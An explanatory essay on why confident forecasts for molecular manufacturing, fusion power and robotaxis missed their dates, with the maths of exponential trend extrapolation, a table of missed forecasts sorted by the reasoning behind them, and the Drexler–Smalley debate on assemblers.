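# Why confident forecasts for nanotechnology, fusion and self-driving cars missed, and what that implies for AI forecasts

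## The three technologies and where they stand

Scientists, companies and advocates expected molecular manufacturing, fusion power and self-driving cars by particular dates, but none had arrived as described when those dates came. Molecular manufacturing means building objects by using programmable molecular machines to guide molecules into place. Fusion power is electricity generated by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the sun. A self-driving car steers, brakes and watches the road with no human driver. All three come up in debates over how far to trust forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), usually as warnings. But their outcomes differ a good deal, as one forecast from each field shows.

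The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), an advocacy group, published its timetable for molecular manufacturing in 2003. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, recalled that the group had called the technology possible by 2010, likely by 2015 and almost certain by 2020. By 2008 CRN had postponed its dates by about five years. The revised dates have also passed, and nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system.

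The best-known early forecast for fusion came from Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted useful electric power from fusion by 1975. According to TIME's *The Atomic Future*, some scientists thought him highly optimistic, while Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. In 2022 a laser laboratory in California got more energy out of fusion fuel than its lasers had delivered to it. No fusion machine has yet fed electricity into a grid.

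Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, announced in August 2016 that the company would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road by 2021. Ford planned to supply it in high volume to taxi and ride-hailing services (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*), but never brought it into service. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, did build a driverless taxi service using other cars, and by September 2026 it offered rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

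### Molecular manufacturing and the two meanings of "nanotechnology"

The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea of molecular manufacturing for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). His central device was the assembler, a programmable machine of molecular size that would build other structures, including copies of itself. It would move a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece and hold it there until a chemical bond formed. Fleets of assemblers would build large objects together. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* gives the examples of an SUV, a sailboat and a spacecraft, all made automatically from cheap feedstock.

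Later versions of the proposal replace the free-moving assembler with a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of proponents, describes this as a system perhaps small enough to fit on a desktop. It would use electricity, cooling and a simple gas such as propane or acetylene to make products with every atom in its intended place.

Copying matters because objects contain so many atoms. According to a 2015 review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Drexler's *Nanosystems* proposed devices that could each perform more than a million operations per second, and systems that could build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation adds one atom, finishing in that time takes about 5 × 10^15 devices working side by side. Nobody could make that many one at a time, but Drexler also proposed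 production systems that could double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds. Starting from one device, reaching the required number at that rate would take about 52 doublings, or roughly six days.

Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether any of this is possible even in principle. Laboratories have since shown some of the elementary operations. The most direct work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, whose coauthors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two long-standing theorists of molecular manufacturing. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, described how they attach carbon to silicon two atoms at a time, at 4 degrees above absolute zero:

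1. They scatter upright "tool" molecules on a silicon surface. Each tool carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom.
2. They hold a flat silicon chip above the tools and strip two hydrogen atoms from it, which leaves a reactive site.
3. They remove the iodine from one tool and line the tool up with the site.
4. They switch off the voltage and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter, taking an image after each step, until the carbon pair bonds to the chip and stays there when the tool withdraws.

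Nine rounds of this, each with a fresh tool, produced an X made of 18 carbon atoms. The team also stacked carbon pairs on pairs already in place, and success rates ranged from 84% to 97% depending on the operation. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reported a different tool that removed a silicon atom in all 163 of its trials. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

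This is real control over chemistry at single sites, but it is a long way from a factory. The tool that does the building is still a laboratory microscope many billions of times heavier than its product, and it does not copy itself. Even Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic account, says that the Ottawa experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler.

The field now called nanotechnology is large and successful, but very little of it is what Drexler meant by the word. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined the term in 1974 for machining to tolerances of a micrometer or less, as MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) recounts. Drexler's 1986 book then tied it to assemblers in the public mind, but other researchers used it differently. By 1990, according to Whole Earth Review (1990), the director of Cornell's nanofabrication facility used it for chip-making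 at ever smaller scales, and an MIT chemist used it for the synthesis of organic molecules.

Over the following decade, mainstream chemists and physicists filled the field with work they could test, such as carbon nanotubes and molecular wires. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a critic of assemblers, told MIT Technology Review that Drexler was "now almost a bystander" at his own institute's conferences. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) still warned of the word's "strange dual meaning", but in everyday use it had come to mean the materials scientists' work. The 2015 US budget gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than $1.5 billion, but Open Philanthropy found no focused program on atomically precise manufacturing, a term it uses almost interchangeably with molecular manufacturing. Meanwhile, shops sold sunscreen, lipstick and ski wax containing "nanoparticles".

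Some products of the newer field matter far more than ski wax. The physicist Richard Jones points out in *The slow road to digital matter*, on his blog Soft Machines, that research on tiny drug carriers supplied the delivery mechanism for the messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines. Those carriers assemble themselves in liquid, as structures in living cells do, and no machine puts their atoms in place. They count as nanotechnology in the current sense but do nothing to fulfill CRN's forecast.

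### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atoms, whereas today's nuclear plants split heavy ones. Most reactor designs would fuse deuterium and tritium, forms of hydrogen with one and two neutrons respectively. Together they make helium and a fast neutron, which carries off most of the energy. *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), explains that this pair fuses far more readily than any other.

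Fusion is still hard to achieve. Both nuclei carry a positive charge, so they repel each other, and the strong nuclear force that would bind them acts only when they almost touch. They get that close only if they are moving very fast, so the gas has to be very hot. Even then, most bounce off each other. A reactor therefore has to keep its fuel hot enough, dense enough and together for long enough that fusion makes up for the heat leaking away. For deuterium and tritium in a practical machine, that takes temperatures above about 100 million degrees Celsius. The center of the sun is cooler, at roughly 15 million degrees, but the sun can fuse its fuel slowly because its gravity holds the fuel in place for billions of years.

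At these temperatures, electrons separate from their atoms and the fuel becomes a plasma, a cloud of charged particles. No solid vessel can hold it, because any contact would cool the plasma and damage the wall. Engineers have pursued two main ways to confine the plasma.

Magnetic confinement works because charged particles follow magnetic field lines. The leading design is the tokamak, which was invented in the Soviet Union. It is a ring-shaped chamber in which external magnets and a current through the plasma create a field that keeps the fuel away from the walls. The plasma is much less dense than air, so the machine has to hold in the heat for a comparatively long time, on the order of seconds in a power plant.

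In laser fusion, a form of inertial confinement, lasers instead deliver a pulse of energy to a tiny capsule of fuel, directly or by way of X-rays. The capsule's outer layer explodes and drives the rest inward. John Nuckols, the American physicist who worked out the idea around 1960, calculated that a droplet of fuel could reach 100 times the density of lead. The compressed fuel burns in well under a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart. A power plant would have to repeat this several times a second.

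The 2022 result came from a laser machine, the National Ignition Facility, which reached ignition, the point at which fusion heats the fuel enough to sustain the burn. Its scientific gain, or Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel, passed 1. That ratio leaves out the electricity the lasers drew, which was much larger. The facility exists mainly for nuclear weapons research and has no equipment for generating power. IFP wrote that, as of July 2024, no magnetic machine had reached ignition and nobody had built a reactor of any kind that produced net power.

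### Self-driving cars

People use "self-driving" for at least three different abilities. One is driver assistance, which takes over part of the work while a person remains in charge. It includes automatic emergency braking, as well as systems that steer and brake by themselves for long stretches but need someone to watch the road and be ready to step in. Ford's chief technical officer, Raj Nair, told reporters that the company considered it dangerous for cars to hand control back when they meet an obstacle. Durbin wrote that Ford's engineers could find no way to keep drivers alert.

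A driverless service in a limited area operates with no human driver in the car. The operator chooses the streets and conditions, and within them the car must cope with whatever happens or stop safely. A robotaxi is a taxi that works this way. A more ambitious goal is a car that can drive anywhere, on any road and in any weather that a competent human could manage.

The engineering body SAE International ranks these abilities on a scale where level 4 covers the limited-area service and level 5 means driving anywhere. Ford called its planned vehicle "fully autonomous", but Mobility Engineering's *Ford Promises Full-Autonomous Car in 2021* identified it as level 4, which ITS International (2016) noted is one level below full automation. Ford had promised a robotaxi, so the fair comparison is with robotaxis rather than with cars that can drive anywhere.

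Waymo's business fits the description, including the boundaries. It grows by adding territory to a map, and in late October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It is also well past the demonstration stage. California's regulator counted about 1.5 million driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or some 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

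### Late, partial and absent arrival

A forecast has missed if its date passes before anyone reaches its goal. That covers very different situations, so it helps to separate three:

- **Late:** someone has reached the goal as the forecaster stated it, after the date.
- **Partial:** the central effect works at some scale or in some setting, but nobody has delivered the use that the forecaster described.
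- **Absent:** nobody has produced the central effect at all.

These labels are as of December 2026 and can change. The delay is measurable for a technology that arrived late, but nobody yet knows whether an absent one will arrive after a long delay or never.

Molecular manufacturing is absent. The central effect in CRN's forecast was general-purpose manufacturing by molecular systems that could also make more of themselves, and nobody has built even a crude prototype of that. The Ottawa experiments could support a rating of "partial", since any assembler would need to place atoms reliably. Chemists have also made molecular machines that build other molecules, such as one reported in 2013 by David Leigh's group in Manchester that links amino acids into short chains, but these are very limited. CRN had called 2010 only possible and 2020 almost certain, so its forecast did not fail until 2020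 passed.

Fusion counts as partly achieved, though this depends a little on which version of Bhabha's forecast one uses. TIME reported that he predicted useful electric power. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, quotes him as saying that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades, which, taken literally, is a much easier goal. A tokamak at Princeton briefly released 10 megawatts of fusion power in 1994, while absorbing about three times as much in heating, so a generous judge could call that forecast about twenty years late. But Bhabha went on to say that the world's energy problems would then be solved forever. Only a working source of fusion power could do that, and none exists after 71 years.

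Robotaxis are late, but how late depends on what was forecast. Waymo opened a small driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, so a forecast of the first robotaxi by 2021 would have come true. Ford had forecast high volumes, which the industry took several years longer to reach, and Ford's own purpose-built car has not appeared. Forecasts of a car that drives itself anywhere have been only partly met, because robotaxis still operate only within mapped areas.

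## Exponential forecasts and the reasoning actually used

A missed date is hard to interpret without knowing how the forecaster chose it. Some forecasters extend an exponential trend, in which a quantity doubles over equal periods of time. Others argue that something is physically possible and then guess a date, and still others announce a schedule and try to keep it. An error that would be surprising with one method can be routine with another. Most of the famous dates for molecular manufacturing, fusion and self-driving cars were not based on an exponential trend.

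### How long a trend takes to reach a goal

An exponential forecast needs three numbers: the present value of some measured quantity (x₀), its doubling time (T), and a threshold (X), which is the value the quantity must reach before the forecast comes true. After t years the quantity has grown to

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

and it reaches the threshold when

t = T · log₂(X/x₀).

The logarithm counts the doublings that remain, and each of them takes T years.

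The Human Genome Project shows the method at its best. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has written forecasts since the 1980s, described it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*. In the mid-1990s, halfway through a planned 15 years, researchers had collected only 1% of the human genome. But the amount of data was doubling every year, and going from 1% to 100% takes only log₂(100), or 6.6, doublings, so the project was on schedule. It finished two years early. It helped that the measured quantity was the goal, so everyone knew the exact threshold.

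The threshold X is usually a guess, but the date the formula gives is not very sensitive to errors in it. If a forecaster sets X too low by a factor of 1,000, the forecast leaves out only about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The goal then arrives about ten years late if progress doubles every year, or about 18 years late if it doubles every 1.8 years, which is roughly how fast fusion's triple product (plasma density times temperature times energy confinement time) grew for some decades.

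Kurzweil (2001) relied on this property in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected others to choose very different figures, but argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years.

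Mistakes about the doubling time, T, can throw a forecast off by more, because the wait is T times the number of doublings needed. If a goal is 20 doublings away and each takes two years instead of one, it will be reached 20 years later than forecast. Kurzweil put the doubling time for computing at about a year and expected it to keep shrinking, so that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing power he had projected, even on his own data. A hundredfold shortfall is 6.6 doublings, so the milestone would come about seven years late if computing power per dollar doubles every year from then on, and about 13 years late if it doubles every two years.

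When the trend is fast, a miss of many decades needs a further explanation. Either the trend slowed, so that each doubling took longer than the last, or the forecaster measured something other than the bottleneck, the requirement whose slow progress limits the pace of the whole project. In the second case, the curve can cross X on time without bringing the goal any closer. Kurzweil allowed for this with machine intelligence, saying that powerful enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient, because someone also had to work out the software.

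### Why exponential trends bend

Technologies improve because people work on them, so a steady trend in time usually depends on a steady trend in effort. The best evidence for this comes from the costs of manufactured goods. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed that the cost of a unit falls as a power of the total number ever built. If y is the unit cost and x is cumulative production, Wright's law is

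y = B · x^(−w)

where B and w are constants. Each doubling of the total cuts the cost by the same percentage. The generalized form of Moore's law, by contrast, makes cost depend on time alone:

y = B · e^(−mt).

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, and researchers have since extended it to many other products.

Devendra Sahal, a researcher on technological change, noticed that Wright's law and Moore's law are equivalent as long as cumulative production keeps growing exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost that falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also describes the laws as compatible under this condition.

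Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked this against 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and their measured values of w were close to m/g, as expected from Sahal's argument. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed the relation and explained that it works so well partly because cumulative production grows more smoothly than yearly production, since one bad year has little effect on the total.

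Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as a stand-in for the effort that people have invested. The same algebra therefore applies to a research program. Let performance P be a power of cumulative effort E:

P = c · E^w.

If yearly effort doubles every D years, cumulative effort soon does too. Performance, which grows as cumulative effort to the power w, then rises exponentially, doubling every D/w years. If yearly effort instead stays flat at e, cumulative effort after t years is e·t, so performance grows only as t^w and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

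The difference becomes very large if the threshold is far away. If w = 1 and the budget has doubled every two years for a long time, total spending so far equals about 2.9 years of spending at the current rate. The table shows how long further improvement takes if the budget keeps doubling and if it stays at today's level.

| Improvement still needed | Years if the budget keeps doubling | Years if the budget freezes |
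|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 6.6 | 26 |
| 100 times | 13 | 290 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 2,900 |

A larger w reduces the effect. With w = 2, a thousandfold improvement takes about 88 years on a frozen budget and ten on a growing one. With either value of w, the slowdown is easy to overlook at first. In the table, the first doubling after the freeze comes less than a year late, which a forecaster could blame on bad luck.

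Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, then compared its predictions with the actual later costs. Wright's law did best over 37,745 such comparisons, with Moore's law not far behind. The results were close because of Sahal's relation: as long as production grows exponentially, the two laws predict nearly the same costs, so the data can hardly separate them. The researchers noted that yearly production seldom fell much in their sample. The frozen-budget figures in the last column follow from Wright's law, which has some support, but few of the 62 histories tested it without exponential growth in production.

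The sample also includes only technologies with at least ten years of cost and production figures, so all of them were already being made and sold. No such record existed for assemblers, fusion power plants or robotaxis when the forecasts for them appeared.

If a product improves slowly, it can be hard to predict when it will reach a given price, even from a long record. From home solar costs for 1977 to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected range for 2030 of 0.4 to 11 cents, or about a factor of five either way. On their central projection the cost halves every 6.3 years, so a factor of five in cost equals about 15 years of progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer an explanation for such wide ranges. They model each cost trend as a random walk with drift, in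 which chance shocks accumulate instead of canceling out, and found that the resulting formula for forecast errors worked well on 53 technologies. A slowly improving technology can therefore miss its forecast date by a decade or more even if its underlying rate of improvement stays the same.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's dates rest on a much broader claim than Wright's or Moore's. His law of accelerating returns holds that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. He accepted that any one method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, but he argued that a new method takes over whenever an old one levels off. He counted five methods in computing since the 1890 US census: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors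 and integrated circuits. He expected the shrinking of flat chips to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

For computing, he backed this up with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since engineers use computers to design better ones. Together these give

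dW/dt = k · W

and the solution is an exponential. He then let spending on computers grow exponentially too, which makes W grow faster than exponentially and the doubling time shrink. That matched his data, in which computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

With flat spending, Kurzweil's first equation still gives an exponential, whereas Wright's law gives only a power of time. Kurzweil's model includes a feedback in which better computers make the next round of research more productive. A working assembler might have the same effect, because it could build better assemblers, but only once somebody had made the first one. Fusion plants and robotaxis have no obvious feedback of this kind.

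Kurzweil nevertheless applied the law to molecular manufacturing. He recalled a panel on which a Nobel laureate had said that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a century of progress at the current rate, but he held that the rate was doubling every decade, so the work would take only 25 years. With a steady ten-year doubling, it would take about 30 years. Getting down to 25 requires the doubling itself to speed up, which he also assumed.

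In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil predicted "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, as Soft Machines recounts, and superhuman AI in 2029. In 2008 he described nanotechnology in The Christian Science Monitor as an information technology whose capability doubles about every year.

This was a true exponential forecast, and its date has passed. Its main weakness is that nobody had measured x. Kurzweil did have a trend in size, as he estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. But etching chips more finely does little to show that a molecular machine can place atoms and copy itself. If capability had doubled every year from 2008 to 2025, it would have grown more than 100,000-fold. In 2005 Richard Jones, the physicist who wrote Soft Machines, listed six practical obstacles to molecular nanotechnology, and two decades later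 he did not think anyone had made much progress on them.

Kurzweil's forecast is only about a year overdue. Even if he misjudged the threshold by a factor of 1,000, annual doubling would still reach it by about 2035. The lack of even a crude prototype is stronger evidence of a much longer miss than the passing of 2025.

### What the other dates rested on

In the chapter on prediction in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that engineers "cannot accurately predict when a technology will be developed". His example was the space shuttle, which was clearly possible, although forecasts of its first launch were wrong by several years and forecasts of its cost by billions of dollars. He compared technology to a race toward the limits set by natural law, in which an observer can predict the finish line but not the pace of the runners. Some later writers credit the book with a forecast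 of assemblers within 30 years, or by 2016, but that reading is hard to reconcile with this chapter.

Drexler did mention dates when people pressed him, and they varied a good deal:

- MIT Technology Review summed up his expectation as "a few decades".
- At a US Senate hearing in 1992 he declined to calculate a rate of progress, but said that 15 years would not be surprising for major applications.
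- In 1994 he offered two "conservative" figures, according to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organization founded around his ideas. People counting on the benefits should plan on 20 years, and people worried that a competitor would get there first should plan on ten.
- Idle Words (2003), a blog, reported from one of his talks that assemblers would become possible "within perhaps the next fifty years".

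The 1994 figures are safety margins rather than estimates like the others, and they differ because the two groups stand to lose from opposite errors. Thirty years is a fair midpoint of all the figures, but Drexler did not derive it from anything. He had an argument that physical law permits a machine. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepted much of that argument but noted that it is little guide to speed. It would be just as consistent with technology growing at its current rate for another few centuries before reaching the limits Drexler described.

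Bhabha reasoned in a similar way about fusion. He told the Geneva conference in 1955 that the hydrogen bomb already released fusion energy, and that no known science ruled out releasing it in a controlled way. He added that the first fission reactor was less than 15 years old, which may be why he forecast controlled fusion within two decades.

Later fusion dates came mostly from funded plans, in which officials list the machines they intend to build and estimate how long each will take. These plans are often conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated condition is met, such as a level of funding. The US fusion plan of 1976 gave different dates for different budgets. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, describes several later plans. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a law that set a national goal of a working demonstration plant by about 2000. The National Ignition Facility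 aimed for ignition in 2010 and then in 2012, but did not achieve it until 2022. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, was due to produce its first plasma in 2020.

Companies set most of the dates for self-driving cars after a run of striking demonstrations. Rinehart (2024), in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, traces the demonstrations to desert races run by the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 the best entry covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. A Stanford team won the race a year later, and in 2007 cars drove a 60-mile urban course among traffic. By 2010 the public knew that Google's cars were driving themselves on ordinary roads, with staff on board.

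Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, told a TED audience in 2015 that his elder son would be old enough for a driver's license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he would not need one. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that year that autonomy was "a much easier problem than people think it is". In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car apparently driving itself, but a former engineer at the company later testified that he had helped to stage it. According to *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars*, in Communications of the ACM, Musk predicted full autonomy in 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2021.

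The races showed that a car could complete a route once, but they didn't measure how far that was from completing nearly every route, as a taxi service requires. In a 2017 passage that Gizmodo quotes, the consultancy McKinsey expected cars able to drive themselves within limited areas to appear in about five years, but warned that validating them might take years more because engineers would have to expose them to a great many uncommon situations. Honda promised only a car that could drive itself in restricted conditions with a driver on call, and delivered it about three months late.

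The table lists the main forecasts that gave a date and missed it, grouped by the reasoning they relied on most. Some belong in more than one category, since a company target may also be based on a demonstration.

| Forecaster and year | What was to arrive | Date | Main reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1994 | Molecular manufacturing | 2014, as a cautious planning date | Proof of possibility | Foresight Institute |
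| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003 | Molecular manufacturing | "Almost certain" by 2020 | Proof of possibility | Treder |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | Exponential trend | Soft Machines |
| Bhabha, 1955 | Useful fusion power | 1975 | Proof of possibility | TIME |
| US fusion program, 1976 | Demonstration reactor | Depended on the budget | Funded plan | The plan itself |
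| US Congress, 1980 | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | Funded plan | Fumento |
| National Ignition Facility | Ignition | 2010, then 2012 | Funded plan | Fumento |
| ITER | First plasma, then full fusion | 2020 and 2023 | Funded plan | Fumento |
| Lockheed Martin, 2014 | Working compact fusion reactor | About 2024 | Company target | Fumento |
| Musk, 2013 | Self-driving Teslas | 2016 | Company target | Rinehart |
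| Baidu, 2015 | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers | 2020 | Company target | Rinehart |
| Urmson, 2015 | Cars good enough to make a license unnecessary | About 2019 | Demonstration | His TED talk |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Company target | Gizmodo |
| Ford, 2016 | Robotaxis in high volume | 2021 | Company target | Durbin |
| General Motors, 2018 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels | 2019 | Company target | Rinehart |
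| Musk, 2017 to 2021 | Full autonomy | End of 2021, in the last version | Demonstration | Communications of the ACM |

Only one of the 16 entries, Kurzweil's, extends an exponential trend. Of the others, six are company targets, four are funded plans, three rest on a proof of possibility and two on demonstrations. The fusion plans don't count as exponential forecasts, although the triple product was rising exponentially when officials drew up some of them. Their dates changed with their budgets, so they were based on funding and construction schedules, and the triple product measured only the plasma.

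Fumento notes that fusion's proponents had been saying for 60 years that it was 30 years away, and a writer for the Foresight Institute wondered whether molecular manufacturing always appears to be about 20 years off. On a steady exponential trend, each passing year brings the threshold a year closer. If the predicted wait stays the same for decades, either the forecasters are not extrapolating from such a trend or they keep raising the threshold as fast as the technology improves.

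The table contains only misses, so it cannot show how often each kind of reasoning fails. These three technologies also offer very little evidence for or against forecasts that extend a measured exponential trend, because only one forecast in the table did so, and it used a trend from computing.

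## Molecular manufacturing: why a design argued to be possible was not built

Drexler made a detailed case that physics permits molecular manufacturing, and parts of it have held up well. The forecast dates have not.

### What Drexler's argument establishes

The argument has three premises:

1. Living cells are full of machines made of molecules, so such machines are possible.
2. Physical law also permits machines of this size in stiffer materials than cells use.
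3. Calculation can show how fast and how accurately such machines would work, even before anybody knows how to make them.

Cells provide the strongest evidence. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) lists the parts a machine needs, such as struts, cables, motors, bearings and pumps, and identifies a biological counterpart for each. One of its examples is the ribosome, which follows genetic instructions to link amino acids into proteins. It contains more than 50 protein molecules, which assemble themselves even in a test tube.

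Drexler proposed getting from cells to stiffer machines in two generations. Engineers would first design new proteins that fold into useful parts. The resulting protein machines would then build a second generation from compact, strongly bonded solids that could work without water. In 1981 chemists could not even predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler replied that an engineer has an easier task than a scientist because the engineer can choose which protein to make. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, engineers would still have 10^600 to choose from.

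Drexler published the calculations later, in *Nanosystems*, and outlined one of them in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). If a conveyor carries molecular parts spaced one nanometer apart at 10 centimeters per second, 100 million parts pass each second. He divided by 100 to allow for everything else a factory has to do, leaving a million operations per second for each device. At that rate, a nanofactory about a meter across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds.

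None of these arguments gives a date. Cells show that molecular machines can exist, but a New York Times reviewer of *Engines of Creation* cited them as a reason to expect a long wait, because evolution took about two billion years to get from the earliest cells to a nerve cell. Many machines that are physically possible will never be built. The calculations estimate how fast a finished factory would run, but not how fast the research leading to it would go. In the formula for an exponential trend, the argument shows at most that the threshold X is attainable, and it gives no starting value x₀ or doubling time T.

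Drexler knew this, and in the 1981 paper he warned twice against underestimating the time and effort involved. He was also right about protein design. By 1988 chemists had designed a protein from scratch that folded as they intended and was far more stable than natural proteins of its size, although they still could not predict how natural proteins fold. Protein design has since become a large field, and one of its pioneers, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Yet nobody has used designed proteins to build the second generation of stiff machines, so early success in protein design did not show when the next step would follow.

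At the 1992 Senate hearing, Senator Al Gore asked Drexler what advances he would expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of federal and private support that biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler said that he could calculate how molecular machinery behaves, but not "the rate of progress of a research program" that faces a whole series of challenges. He gave his 15-year estimate only after this caveat.

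Gore had asked for a conditional forecast, and support on that scale never came, so the passing of 2007 neither confirms nor refutes the answer. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a book chapter by Drexler and his co-authors, similarly called the timetable unpredictable and said it would depend on how people chose to spend their time and resources.

### Building the first assembler without an assembler

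Somebody has to build the first assembler without using another assembler. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides compared discussing assemblers to discussing how to build cars in a world without lathes, drill presses or welders.

Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that a simple two-armed assembler would contain about 16 million atoms in a cube 67 nanometers on a side. According to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, IBM researchers took 22 hours in 1989 to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters IBM. At that pace, placing 16 million atoms would take roughly 1,150 years. Xenon was also an easy case because the atoms only had to slide across a cold surface and did not form strong bonds.

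Mistakes are as serious a problem as speed. The Ottawa team's most reliable operation succeeds 97% of the time. If every operation has to succeed and nobody can repair a fault, the chance of a perfect product drops below one half after 23 operations. Building an assembler of 16 million atoms, two atoms at a time, takes 8 million operations, so for an even chance of a flawless one, each operation could fail only about once in 12 million attempts.

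Checking for mistakes would greatly reduce errors, because the final error rate, as Drexler pointed out in 1981, is roughly the raw error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the checks miss. With a raw failure rate of 3%, a check that missed one fault in 300,000 would almost be good enough, as long as the machine could also undo the faults it found. Some cells use this method to copy DNA with about one error per 100 billion units. But the equipment for checking and undoing has to work at the same tiny scale, so it adds to what somebody must build first.

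Proponents disagreed on where to start. Freitas favored improving the microscopes that already move single atoms, while Drexler favored designed proteins and other soft molecules. *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005) described several possible routes and said that choosing between them would take further study.

The early steps would also have earned little money. Chip-makers could sell each generation of smaller transistors and use the income to develop the next. An assembler program would have to pay for perhaps 10 to 20 years of research before it had a product, and the first assemblers would mostly be used to make better assemblers, which rivals might also learn to do. Open Philanthropy recorded that Drexler himself thought early versions of his first device, a molecular "3D printer" working in liquid, would probably matter less than existing work in synthetic biology.

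### Smalley and the National Research Council

Richard Smalley thought that no route would work. According to the subtitle of his September 2001 *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", molecular robots would "never" arrive. His "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so too few would fit around a reaction to control it. His "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would cling to the fingers holding them.

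Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003, which the Foresight Institute published. He wrote that proposed assemblers had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise chemistry without them. A tool can carry one reactive molecule and release it when the molecule bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool.

The two men continued the argument that December in C&EN, the American Chemical Society's magazine. The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, which gives Drexler's side, reports that Smalley now accepted tools resembling enzymes or ribosomes, but argued that they work only in water and could make only the materials found in living things. Drexler answered that this view of enzymes was 19 years out of date. In Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he added that he had found no scientist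 willing to endorse the claim about water.

Drexler made the stronger case in this exchange, and the Ottawa experiments, whose tools place carbon without fingers or water, now support him on both points. They show that such a reaction is possible, but not whether anyone can run a factory on it. None of the people consulted for Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) suggested that the exchange had decided the larger question. Even a complete victory for Drexler would not have shown when assemblers would be built, because he and Smalley were arguing about whether they were possible.

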